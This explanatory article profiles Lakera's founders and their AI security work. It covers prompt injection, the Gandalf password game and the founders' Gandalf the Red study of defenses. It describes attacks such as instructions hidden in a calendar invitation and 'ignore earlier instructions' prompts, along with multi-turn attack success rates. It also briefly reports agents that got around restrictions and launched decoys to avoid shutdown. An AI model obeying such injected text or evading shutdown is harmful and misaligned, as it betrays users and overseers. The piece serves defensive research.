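# Lakera's founders on AI security: David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft

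## The three founders, their roles and their earlier work

Lakera is a Zurich company that makes software to protect applications built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer instructions written in ordinary language. David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded it in 2021, and the Israeli security firm Check Point bought it in September 2025. Its best-known creation is Gandalf, an online game in which people try to persuade an LLM to reveal a password. Lakera first made a product for testing computer-vision models, which identify objects such as pedestrians or runways in camera images. Two of the three founders came from a firm that was trying to make aircraft fly themselves.

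### Prompt injection and Gandalf

Businesses that put an LLM into a product usually rent the model rather than train it themselves. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A shop might use its system prompt to tell the model to talk only about orders and to keep the staff discount code secret. But the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the developer's instructions from anyone else's.

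Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes an LLM depart from its developer's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by typing into the shop's chat window. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in an email, document or website that the model later reads, perhaps while working for a user who doesn't know it is there.

The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can leak the discount code. An AI agent, which is an LLM connected to tools, can also send email, run code or make payments, so a sentence hidden in an invoice could cause it to make a bank transfer.

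Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, is a guardrail, a check outside the model that inspects its inputs or outputs and blocks those that look harmful. Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues at Citi's venture arm, which invested in Lakera in 2024, reported in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts* that Guard caught over 97.6 percent of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 0.16 percent of harmless ones. They do not describe the "user testing" behind these figures, so the figures are closer to a sales claim than a measurement.

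Gandalf, a game online since May 2023, lets the public try red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. An LLM holds a password, the player writes to it in ordinary language, and whoever extracts the password moves up to a level with stricter defenses. By July 2026 the game had drawn almost two million users, according to Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, in Computer Weekly's *Check Point builds homegrown AI model as attack barriers collapse*. Their attempts give Lakera a steady supply of new attacks to train its defenses on.

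### Haber and Kraft at Daedalean

David Haber, who is not the Andreessen Horowitz investor of the same name, studied computer science at Imperial College London. Some directories credit him with a doctorate, but his speaker biography, The Anchor Group's *David Haber*, lists only a master's degree. Before Lakera he spent about ten years building AI systems in finance, healthcare and aerospace. The Org's directory entry, *David Haber*, lists two companies from this period, Soma Analytics, where he had a leading role and worked on machine learning for mental health, and Cognitir, which he co-founded to teach technical skills to students and professionals. He then joined Daedalean, a company developing autonomous flight, and according to Carbonara and colleagues became its head of AI in under a year.

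Kraft also worked at Daedalean, as head of visual positioning. He built what ZenML's podcast guest page, *Matthias Kraft*, describes as a vision-based equivalent of GPS, a system that uses camera images to work out where it is. He had earlier earned a PhD in theoretical physics from Imperial, according to Inovia's *Matthias Kraft biography*. His subject, according to ZenML, was transformation optics, a technique for designing exotic devices such as invisibility cloaks.

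An error rate of one in a hundred is acceptable in an app that labels photos, but in an aircraft's positioning system it could cause a crash. People who have worked on such positioning systems tend to distrust average scores, and that distrust appears throughout Lakera's early writing.

### Rojas-Carulla's research on cause and effect

Rojas-Carulla has an engineering degree from the École des Ponts ParisTech, a master's in mathematics from Cambridge, and a PhD in machine learning from Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute, according to The Org's *Mateo Rojas*. He worked as a quantitative analyst at Credit Suisse, a software engineer at Google and a researcher at Facebook (now Meta). Lakera says he also worked at Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, and that his industry work included large language models.

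Rojas-Carulla's doctorate dealt with a problem that affects every deployed model: the conditions in which people use it differ from those in which its training data was collected. The main result is in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, which first appeared in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2018. In it, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues asked which input variables a model should use if it must work in a setting that supplied none of its training data.

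Suppose a model predicts the severity of a patient's illness from the patient's exposure to a toxin, which causes the illness, and a laboratory reading, which the illness causes. The biology linking exposure to illness is the same in every hospital, but the reading depends on the machine. Severity equals exposure plus random noise, and the reading equals severity plus further noise, with exposure and both noises each having a variance of 1. A model that uses exposure alone has an average squared error of 1. A model that makes the best use of both clues has an error of 0.5, so anyone comparing the two on data from the training hospitals would pick the second. If a hospital whose machine reports on a reversed scale then uses these models, the second model's error rises to 3.5, while the first's stays at 1.

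Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the general version. A set of clues is invariant if its relation to the target is the same in every setting. Among all predictors, the one that uses only an invariant set has the smallest worst-case error across new settings where that relation still holds. For a model much like the hospital example, they also proved that this predictor has lower error on average, provided the unstable clue varies enough between settings.

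They also gave a way to find such clues. It goes through the possible subsets of clues, fits a linear model to each, and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all the training settings. Of the subsets that pass, it keeps the one that predicts best. When there are too many subsets to test, it uses a faster search that changes the subset step by step.

This works only if the relation still holds in a setting nobody has seen yet, so nobody can check that condition from the training data. The paper acknowledges this and argues that no useful guarantee is possible without some assumption of that kind.

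The theorem gives no protection against prompt injection, although the paper describes its worst case as "adversarial". That word refers to a mathematical adversary that can shift the inputs in any way but cannot change the invariant relation. A person attacking an LLM is not limited in this way, so Rojas-Carulla's case for Lakera's approach has to rest on other grounds.

In a second paper, *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (2017), from his time at Facebook, Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz tried to tell cause from effect in a single pair of things, such as a photograph and an altered copy of it. Methods for doing this usually need many observations of both quantities. To get them from two images, the researchers laid a small patch over the same random spot in both, added up the pixel values under it, and repeated this 1,024 times, producing 1,024 pairs of numbers. A standard test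 can then check which number looks like a function of the other plus independent noise, and that direction is the likely direction of cause.

In a small demonstration on 34 stylized versions of 14 photographs, the method identified the original 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In another, it put eight shuffled frames from a video of ink spreading in water back into their true order, one of 40,320 possible orders. A larger test used 10,000 pairs of words, such as "virus" and "death", for which people had labeled the direction of cause. The method was right 75 percent of the time.

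### Testing vision models

When Kraft and Rojas-Carulla appeared on a podcast in August 2022, ZenML's *Safe and Testable Computer Vision with Lakera* introduced their company as an AI safety company that did much of its work in computer vision. Its product, MLTest, looked for faults in a vision model and its data during development. Lakera's *Why testing should be at the core of machine learning development* argued that machine learning developers should go back to testing before release, as ordinary software developers do, an approach it called "test-to-ship".

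The fullest statement of the case is Kraft's. A team builds a vision model, measures it on a small test set with one or two summary scores, and likes what it sees. Kraft (2023), in *Why ML testing is crucial for reliable computer vision*, writes that hitting the target score is the easy part, and that relying on it had misled him personally. He had been too optimistic about how his models would do in production, had promised too much, and had collected the wrong data. He wanted teams to test much more than the score, and from the first prototype on:

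- whether the model holds up when its inputs get worse
- whether a new version brings back an old fault
- whether the data are representative and correctly labeled
- under which conditions, exactly, the model fails

Kraft also argued that altering training images by adding noise or flipping them fixes only some of a model's weaknesses, although many developers assume it is enough to make the model robust. He said a team cannot know which alterations to add until it has measured where the model fails.

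The advice is sensible, and the confession makes it more persuasive than most company writing, though Kraft recommends MLTest several times. His evidence is weaker. He cites a 2022 finding by the research firm Gartner that only 53 percent of AI projects get from prototype to production, and blames the failures on untested robustness, poor data and managers who do not understand a product's limits. The percentage does not establish those causes, because projects also fail when they cost too much or nobody wants them, and Kraft does not compare teams that tested early with teams that did not.

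Rojas-Carulla's essays from the same line of work are more technical. In *Stress-test your models to avoid bad surprises*, written for Lakera, he explains how to test a model without labeling new images. Some changes to an image have a known effect on the right answer. For example, a rotated dog is still a dog, and a mirrored gauge should give a mirrored reading. A tester can therefore gradually degrade labeled images and find the point where the model's answers stop matching the expected ones. In his example, pixels are removed, and the model is considered at higher risk once more than 20 percent of its predictions become unstable. Developers can use this breaking point to decide what data to collect next, and customers can use it to judge when not to trust the product.

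His companion essay for Lakera on data bugs applies the same discipline to the training images. Some images are corrupted or clearly don't belong. Duplicates are a less obvious problem. Copies of an image can end up in both the training and validation sets, which inflates the validation score because the model has already seen that image. Simple automatic tests catch many of these problems, but it is harder to notice when the data set lacks kinds of images that the finished system will encounter.

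Lakera's work on LLMs differs greatly from its earlier work on problems such as fog and missing pixels, because human attackers in effect study the test results and come back with something worse. A fixed list of stress tests would therefore not have been enough for LLMs.

Kraft's one published remark on the change is on Lakera's company page. He says that traditional security could not handle AI's particular problems and concludes that "securing AI is an AI-first problem", meaning that it requires a deep understanding of the technology and defenses that adapt as the AI they protect does. Haber told *Fortune* that Lakera runs its checks on its own models because using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT would be a "terrible idea" (Goldman, 2024, *Lakera snags $20 million*).

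Kraft's remark is three sentences on a marketing page, without a supporting argument. Lakera lists two essays under his name, both about computer vision. The remark, the podcast and the research he co-wrote with colleagues make up nearly all of his public record on AI security. Rojas-Carulla is the founder who has argued the AI-first position at length.

### Who does what in 2026

Haber was Lakera's chief executive until the sale. Check Point (2026) calls him "VP, AI Security" in a press release of March 23, 2026.

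The other two founders swapped roles. In 2022 Rojas-Carulla was chief technology officer and Kraft was chief product officer. By July 2024 Kraft was chief technology officer, and Goldman's article calls Rojas-Carulla chief product officer. But Carbonara and colleagues, announcing the same funding round, call Rojas-Carulla CSO. At a security company that usually means chief security officer, but here it almost certainly means chief scientist, the title in his Lakera author biography. Since the sale, The Org has listed him as head of research for AI agent security at Check Point. Lakera's research page lists him twice, once as head of research and once as chief scientist and co-founder. The first is probably his job at Check Point and the second his old title at the startup.

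Kraft's current role is unclear. Lakera's company page still lists him as chief technology officer, but it also describes Lakera as an investor-backed startup, so it is good evidence only for his role before the sale.

The team has stayed in Zurich, where Lakera's old base is now Check Point's global center for AI security research and development. According to Computer Weekly, the team is leading the training of a small language model that deals only with cyber security, and the training data includes what players type into Gandalf.

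## Haber on safety, prompt injection and agents

Haber gave the fullest account of his views in the summer of 2023, a few months after Gandalf went online, on The Secure Developer, the security company Snyk's podcast. The transcript, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, is worth reading closely because the host, Guy Podjarny, kept pressing him on definitions. Podjarny wasn't neutral, since he co-founded Snyk, and in Pulse 2.0's *Lakera*, an interview from later that year, Haber listed Snyk's co-founders among Lakera's early investors.

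### Safety and security

Haber considers a system safe if it behaves correctly and as expected within its operating conditions, which engineers write down first. An aircraft may fly only at certain altitudes, and doctors may use a medical device only on the kinds of patients its makers tested it on. Anything outside those conditions counts as potentially unsafe. Haber likes this approach because it lets engineers be modest and guarantee behavior only in a small part of the world.

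Security, for him, means keeping that behavior once outsiders start trying to break it. If a car's camera misreads a road sign because of glare, that is a safety failure, and if somebody has stuck a patch on the sign to fool it, that is a security failure. The engineer wants the same result either way. Haber expects the line between the two fields to fade, and he pointed out that German, Spanish and French use a single word for both. (French in fact has two, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, and aviation is one of the fields that keep them apart.)

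An ordinary software test checks that a given input produces a given output. Podjarny saw this as difficult with a language model because an attacker can type anything and the model can answer anything, so there are unlimited right and wrong behaviors. Haber replied that nobody understands these models well enough to reason about them neuron by neuron. He would rather look at the whole application and ask what input it should expect.

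That is good advice, but it only partly answers the objection. An aircraft's instruments can measure altitude, and nobody changes the altitude to fool them. A stranger can type anything into a chatbot, including text meant to fool it, and no instrument shows when a sentence is outside the approved range. Lakera's customers pay the company mainly to work that out.

### The aviation comparison

Haber told Podjarny that a good neural network might be right 96 or 97 percent of the time, while aerospace requires a failure rate of one in a billion. At face value, a 3 percent error rate is 30 million times too high.

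But the two numbers measure different things. The 3 percent is errors per input, for example per camera image. The aviation figure is failures per flight hour, and it applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft.

Working out the landing system's failure rate per hour from the network's accuracy per picture requires knowing how errors combine. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the system fails only when the network gets nine pictures in a row wrong. If each picture had a 3 percent chance of being wrong regardless of the others, the system would fail less than once in a billion hours, and a 97 percent network would meet the target. In practice the errors come in clumps, because fog can spoil fifty pictures in a row.

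So the factor of 30 million means little, but the comparison supports Kraft's warning against relying on a summary score. The warning matters even more for LLMs, where errors are far from independent because an attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again.

Haber had worked on this problem with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean published "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks", the result of a ten-month project. Haber led it on Daedalean's side, according to Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), a reposted press release. Aviation engineers normally justify software by tracing each part back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, whose behavior comes from its training data, so the project proposed "learning assurance", which extends the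 same discipline to data and training.

Engineers usually draw the older process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA calls the new cycle W-shaped because it adds work on the network in the middle. The team specifies the data, trains the model and verifies it before building it into the aircraft's software and verifying it again. The project worked through one case, a system that uses a camera to guide a landing, and outlined how much data and what failure tolerances each level of safety would require.

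The press release says the analyses show that guaranteeing the safety of neural networks is feasible. EASA's statement is more guarded and notes that the work relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. Haber said in the release that networks needed more work before full certification. The show notes to Swisspreneur's *Why Fortune 500 Companies Are Partnering Up with Lakera AI* (2025) go further, crediting Lakera's team with deploying AI that can't fail "at the scale of a billion flight hours", which can only be a design target. Haber also told Pulse 2.0 that he and Kraft had spent the last decade building autonomous flight systems, but Daedalean started in 2016 and they founded Lakera in 2021.

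The method doesn't carry over to LLMs. One of EASA's worries was that nobody could guarantee a network had no "unintended functions". A shop that uses an LLM to answer questions about orders gets a model that can also write poems and explain how to pick a lock, so nearly everything the model can do is unintended by the shop.

### Prompt injection as code execution

Security people often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website pastes the name a customer types into a command written in SQL, the language of databases. An attacker types a quotation mark followed by their own command, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

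Haber thinks the comparison is inaccurate. Nobody walks around a store speaking SQL, he told Podjarny, whereas people can talk to an LLM in any language and get it to do almost anything. He prefers to compare prompt injection to arbitrary code execution, in which an outsider can run any program on someone else's machine.

The founders' 2025 paper on Gandalf, which Haber co-authored, does compare prompt injection to SQL injection. The two analogies are compatible. SQL injection and prompt injection both exploit a failure to separate instructions from data, though nobody has an equally dependable fix for LLMs. The code-execution analogy describes the consequences and leads to better advice. As Podjarny immediately pointed out, if strangers may be able to run commands on a machine, its owner should cut its network access and keep sensitive data off it.

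The analogy is imperfect because computer code does the same thing every time it runs, while an injected sentence works only on some tries. The two men also compared prompt injection to phishing, in which an attacker talks a person into a mistake, and that comparison accounts better for the inconsistent results.

Haber considers indirect injection the more dangerous kind. In his example, an attacker sends someone a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its text. The victim's AI assistant reads the invitation and deletes the whole calendar, or sends the attacker details of the day's other appointments. The victim may never notice the attack because it is just a few sentences of plain English, which invitations normally contain.

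### Three sources of risk and three kinds of defense

Haber traces the risk to capability, lack of robustness and integration. When Podjarny asked how capability differed from integration, Haber answered that capability is what the model can do by itself and integration is what a company connects it to. He mentioned financial institutions that wanted LLMs to execute trades for clients.

The calendar attack works only if the assistant can carry out a written instruction, doesn't recognize that the instruction comes from a stranger, and has been connected to the calendar. A company that rents its model can do little about how capable the model is or how easily it can be tricked, but it decides what to connect to the model.

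Haber's advice on access rights is the most useful part of the interview. Podjarny asked about a chatbot for personnel data. A company could give the model everyone's records in advance, or let it fetch records when someone asks. Podjarny tells people never to give the model the records in advance. Haber was less absolute, but he warned that a model trained on internal data has absorbed it and can reveal it to the world. He also said the system's design should determine who sees what, so that a manager can get answers from more records than an employee can. This helps protect data such as salaries, because a model can't leak records it never received. Haber's advice is more credible because companies can follow it without buying anything from Lakera.

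Restricting access rights only helps up to a point, however. A calendar assistant needs permission to delete appointments to be useful, so an attacker who hijacks it can use that permission.

Haber also said that people pay too much attention to a model's inputs and should check its outputs as well. An attacker can hide a request in a cipher or a role-play, but a leaked list of salaries may still be recognizable in the output. Podjarny noted that one person's address looks like any other's, so a check on the text alone can't determine whether the user was allowed to see it. Output checks are good at catching types of content that shouldn't appear, but only access rights can keep information from being shown to the wrong user.

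His remaining advice was to learn from attacks. He said that familiar attacks reach a new system within minutes of launch and that simple filters stop them. He thought nearly every other attack was a different variation, and he saw no way to handle these except to collect as many as possible and build defenses from the data. He added that no company could solve AI security and that Lakera didn't claim to.

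He was less modest with Pulse 2.0 a few months later, when he claimed to have the most advanced AI threat database in the world and said that a defender can stop only attacks it knows about. Taken literally, the second claim is an argument against his own product, because a filter that catches only known attacks misses new ones. A large collection of attacks is valuable only if the filter also learns to catch attacks that aren't in it.

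The collection was again the main subject when Haber spoke at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Lakera's summary of the talk, *Advancing AI Security With Insights From The World’s Largest AI Red Team* (Haber, 2024), describes AI systems as "constantly learning and changing". This is misleading about LLMs, because a deployed model normally stays the same until its provider replaces it, though the replacement can be easier to attack.

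### Will the model providers fix it?

Haber told Podjarny that he didn't count on model providers to fix these problems, soon or ever, because correct behavior depends on the application. He had just discussed chatbots for children's toys and for sex toys, where a good answer for one is badly wrong for the other. A provider that trained its model to be safe for everyone would at some point make it less useful to each customer.

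This argument is convincing for content but much weaker for prompt injection, because hardly any developers want their assistant to obey instructions hidden by a stranger. Some cases are awkward, such as a colleague's email with a checklist the user does want carried out, but a provider could still make a great deal of progress with one general rule about whom to obey.

Providers have made that progress. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published test results for Claude Mythos 5 in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Professional red-teamers had planted attacks in 129 browser scenarios and made ten attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting:

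| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 1.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

Without safeguards, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 about five times as often as they did Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The safeguards Anthropic added brought the rate down to zero. These figures support Haber's 2023 view that protection should surround the model. But Anthropic, the model's provider, built that protection itself, which counts against his forecast about who would build it. In his defense, Anthropic planned to deploy the new safeguards across its own products, so a bank that rents the model to run its own agent may need to arrange its own safeguards.

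The zero also calls for some caution. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards after seeing the old ones fail, then tested them on the same 129 scenarios. It has also had to replace the test's attacks with stronger ones from time to time because the old ones no longer worked on newer models. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating Haber's one in a billion the same way would take about three billion scenarios.

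Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also scored zero on the browser test, The Decoder reported. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The same month, OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. But in December 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

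How well a model resists prompt injection also depends heavily on where it works. In that sense, Haber was right about applications. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reported, 17.8 percent of single attempts got through without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

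A public experiment with the same model had a very different result. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file, a task similar to Gandalf. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked, although the assistant's only defense beyond the model's own training was a short list of rules in its prompt. The attackers' task was hard because the assistant was instructed not to reply, which gave them little to learn from, and around the 500th email it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. Even so, anyone judging by Gandalf in 2023 would have expected a leak.

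PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so like Lakera it has a commercial interest in that finding. On balance, Haber was too pessimistic about what providers could do, but he was right that they wouldn't solve the problem completely.

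### Agents

Haber had written about agents by January 2024, when a reader's note, *Internet Of Agents* (gianfree, 2024), summarized his Lakera essay *The Rise of the Internet of Agents*. In the essay, he expects AI agents to deal mostly with one another, while people move from reviewing each result to supervising the network. His main fear is that failures will spread. One hijacked agent would pass bad instructions to the agents it works with, and those agents would pass them on faster than a person could step in.

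The essay gives no numbers, but suppose each hijacked agent sends a malicious message to ten others. If 29.7 percent of them obey, as in the unprotected Mythos 5 test, each hijacked agent creates about three more, and the attack grows until it runs out of targets. If 6.5 percent obey, each creates fewer than one on average, and the attack dies out. Real agents would differ in many ways, and the Anthropic figures come from people attacking browsers. Still, an imperfect defense can stop the attack from spreading if it pushes the average below one, which gets harder as agents have more connections.

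Haber also claims that connected agents are much more likely to cause catastrophic damage than rogue AIs acting of their own accord. He offers no evidence for this, and the two dangers are harder to separate than he suggests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5 and found that, in under 0.01 percent of outputs, the model got around restrictions to finish a task. In one incident, which involved no attacker, several agents accidentally sharing a workspace shut down each other's processes and launched decoys to avoid being shut down themselves.

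A filter that watches what agents do might have caught this, even though there was no malicious text to find. Haber moved toward monitoring actions in Citi Ventures' *Securing Gen AI*, an interview with his investor that seems to combine answers from 2024 and 2025. He wanted companies to write their security rules as a policy and have a layer outside the model enforce it, whichever model they used. This adapts his earlier idea of stated operating conditions. For agents, he said, that layer should treat every action as a transaction to approve or block. If an agent reads an email and then tries to forward it, the layer should judge the forwarding in context.

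He connected this to "zero trust", the security principle that every request must be checked, even if it comes from inside the network. Citi's introduction calls what he has in mind a "security and trust layer" for agents that transact with each other, but Haber hasn't published a design for one. In his essay, he asks for containment, traceability, visibility, accountability and "actionability", but he doesn't explain how an agent would prove whom it works for, or who would decide when two companies' policies conflict. Judging an action "in context" is also hard, because a forwarded invoice could be what the user asked for or what an attacker wanted, and the layer has to determine which from the same text that may have fooled the agent.

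In the same interview Haber said that whole departments and corporations run by agents were probably months away. The only evidence he gave was that some startups were hiring AI engineers first, to automate entire functions.

By March 2026, when Check Point launched its AI Defense Plane product, Haber was describing the challenge as "no longer just what AI says, but what AI can do". He presented this as a change in the security model, but his emphasis had changed more than his view. In 2023 he had already warned Podjarny about assistants that delete calendars and models that trade for clients.

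## What the founders' published experiments found

Haber wanted companies to collect attacks and build their defenses from the data. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the password game to measure how well several defenses work and how much they hinder honest users. The 26 authors, all listed under Lakera, include Haber, Kraft and Rojas-Carulla, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The team tested simple defenses written for the experiment, not Lakera Guard, so the results can't confirm that product's sales figures.

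### How to score a defense

A common way to test a defense is to send it a fixed list of known attacks and count how many it blocks. Pfister and colleagues object that real attackers learn from each refusal and try something else. They also point out that a defense can get a perfect score by blocking every request, which makes the product useless.

Their threat model describes what a developer, an attacker and a user can each do. The developer builds an application and adds a defense. Attackers and users both work in sessions of one or more messages, and they can use each response when writing the next message. Sessions matter because repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If a defense has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each malicious message, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

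The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions that end without a success. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of user sessions that finish without a block. Developer utility combines security, Q, and usefulness to honest users, R:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

In the experiments, Q is AFR and R is SCR. The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1, and a higher λ gives more weight to usefulness.

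Here is an example with invented numbers. Defense X has an AFR of 0.80 and an SCR of 0.95, so its V is 0.80 + 0.15λ. Defense Y has an AFR of 0.95 and an SCR of 0.70, so its V is 0.95 − 0.25λ. Y scores higher when λ is below 0.375, and X scores higher when λ is above it. A bank whose agent makes payments might set λ at 0.2 and pick Y, while a recipe site might set it at 0.8 and pick X.

λ is hard to choose. It has to reflect how much damage an attack does, and also how common attackers are, because AFR doesn't depend on the share of visitors who are hostile. The paper treats all successful attacks as equally serious, though it suggests that developers weight them by severity in practice.

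### The randomized game

Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, Lakera ran a special version of Gandalf and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Lakera randomly assigned each player an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and an application (a general chatbot, a tool that summarizes text in one sentence, or a chatbot that may talk only about wizards).

Players began with an unprotected model and then faced one with a brief protective prompt. Next came three stronger defenses in random order:

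- a word filter, which blocks messages by their wording and any answer containing the password
- a checker, which asks the same LLM in a separate call whether the player has succeeded
- a long system prompt describing in detail what the model must not do

The last level combined the defenses.

Randomization prevented better players from all choosing the same model or task. The password also gives a clear test of success, whereas many data sets depend on someone's judgment of whether a message looks malicious.

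To estimate the downside for honest users, the researchers sent the general chatbot 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public data set. They also wrote 60 harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about good ways to protect a password.

### Narrow tasks and the last level

Players solved fewer levels when the model had a narrower job. When the model was GPT-4, they solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the wizard chatbot and 1.28 against the summarizer. The order was the same for the other two models. This fits Haber's advice to state what an application is for and defend only that.

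However, the summarizer also differs in that it receives the player's message as text to summarize. This imitates an indirect prompt injection, so an attacker must first get the model to treat the text as an instruction. Attacks that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked about half the time against the summarizer and about a fifth of the time against the general chatbot, after a correction for differences in model and level. The researchers did not send the harmless prompts to the two narrower applications, so they didn't measure how much the restrictions interfered with legitimate use.

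The last level seems to contradict the finding about narrow tasks:

| Task | Cleared all three single defenses | Beat the combined defense | Winners as a share of those who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 24.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Summarizer | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Wizard chatbot | 15.7% | 1.0% | 6.4% |

The general chatbot was the easiest to beat by levels solved, but it had the lowest pass rate on the last level. Much of this is because almost a quarter of its players reached that level, including many mediocre ones, while only the strongest 6.3 percent of the summarizer's players did. Among all players who started the game, 0.4 percent beat the summarizer and 0.7 percent beat the general chatbot, so by this measure the summarizer is again harder.

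That doesn't explain the wizard chatbot, which 1.0 percent of its players beat completely. Its last level may have been weaker, since the appendix lists it without the LLM checker, though this could be a typo. A bug also put a wrong password next to the real one in the general chatbot's long prompt until October 21. The researchers thought this made little difference but didn't check. The result could also be due to chance, because the percentages imply only about 60 to 150 winners in the whole experiment.

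The pass rates of 2.9 to 6.4 percent probably make the combined defense look stronger than it is. They match the number of winners divided by everyone who cleared the earlier levels, which would include people who quit without trying the last one. The paper's session data show much higher success for some combinations of model and task. At the last level, 42 percent of sessions succeeded against the GPT-3.5 summarizer, while none did against the GPT-4o-mini general chatbot. AFR has a related weakness, since a player who gets bored after two messages counts as a defeated attacker, while somebody trying to steal money would probably keep going.

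### Combining defenses

To compare the three single defenses on the same attacks, the researchers took the last message from each session with the general and wizard chatbots. They dropped the messages that the brief prompt alone could stop and sent the rest to all three defenses. Only 14.5 percent of these attacks failed against all three, but 87 percent failed against at least one. The defenses therefore miss different attacks, which is a good reason to use several.

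How the developer combines the three defenses affects both how many attacks they stop and how many harmless prompts they block. Blocking a message when any defense flags it stops 87 percent of the attacks but lets through only 62 percent of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. Blocking only when all three flag it lets through 99 percent of those prompts but stops just 15 percent of the attacks. At λ = 0.5, the first rule scores 0.75 and the second 0.57.

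Three yes-or-no votes allow 256 possible rules, so the researchers could try them all. At λ = 0.5, the best rule scored 0.79, slightly better than the strict one. At λ = 0.75, the best rule scored 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the lenient rule and 0.68 for the strict one. The researchers describe no separate data for testing the winning rules and used only 60 harmless prompts, so some of those rules' advantage may be luck.

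The LLM checker did worse than the researchers expected. With GPT-3.5 as the general chatbot, attackers failed in 15 percent of sessions against the checker and 21 percent against the brief prompt alone. The players who faced the checker had already beaten that prompt, so the comparison is unfair to the checker. With GPT-4, the checker raised the failure rate from 20 to 39 percent. Pfister and colleagues attribute the checker's weak performance partly to using the same model as both guard and chatbot, since one attack can fool both. This somewhat supports Haber's objection to using a model to guard itself. But the researchers had put more work into the long prompt than into the checker, and they warn against using their results to rank types of defense.

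### Watching the whole session

Attackers who succeed have usually failed several times first. Pfister and colleagues examined successful sessions in which the winning message had escaped all three single defenses. They calculated that the application would have stopped 75 percent of these attacks if it had ended each session after the combined defense blocked three messages.

The players didn't know about any limit, and a real attacker could open a new session unless the application ties the limit to an account. Still, later work supports looking beyond single messages. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had LLMs attack other LLMs over up to 15 rounds. In one comparison, attackers won 57.4 percent of contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier messages and 31.5 percent when it did.

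Session limits can also shut out honest users. Lakera had no real user sessions, so its researchers constructed some by assuming that users send as many messages as attackers and that each message has the same independent chance of a false alarm. With GPT-4, the combined defense wrongly blocked 1.9 percent of the ordinary prompts and 26.3 percent of the suspicious-looking ones. Under the same assumptions, ending a session after three blocked messages would cut off fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary ten-message sessions, but about half of those in which every message looked suspicious.

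An IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, could be closer to the bad case. False alarms also tend to cluster, because a user whose question gets blocked is likely to rephrase it and get blocked again.

Protective prompts can also shorten answers, a drawback that counting blocked messages does not reveal. Even when GPT-4 blocked nothing, its median answer was about 15 percent shorter under the long protective prompt than without protection, and about 2 percent shorter under the brief one. Length is a crude measure of quality, though, because a short answer can be better than a long one.

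The exact percentages are mostly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all three in the experiment. The game also covers only password extraction by people typing directly into the application, with the summarizer as a partial exception. The arguments for measuring whole sessions and negative effects on users don't depend on those details. Jain and colleagues' results with newer models strongly support measuring whole sessions. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0 to 1 percent of the time in the first round and 7.9 to 16.8 percent of the time after 15 rounds.

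### Gandalf as research data

Lakera published the prompts from the experiment, after removing 33 that contained personal details such as email addresses. The published prompts are a small part of the data Lakera holds. By the time of the paper, players had sent Gandalf over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

Other developers use Gandalf data to test guardrails. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports 15 results for the share of Gandalf attacks that guardrails caught, ranging from 0 to 100 percent. This range shows that the data can distinguish stronger guardrails from weaker ones at catching these attacks, but this test set contains only attacks, so it can't measure false alarms.

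### Testing the model inside an agent

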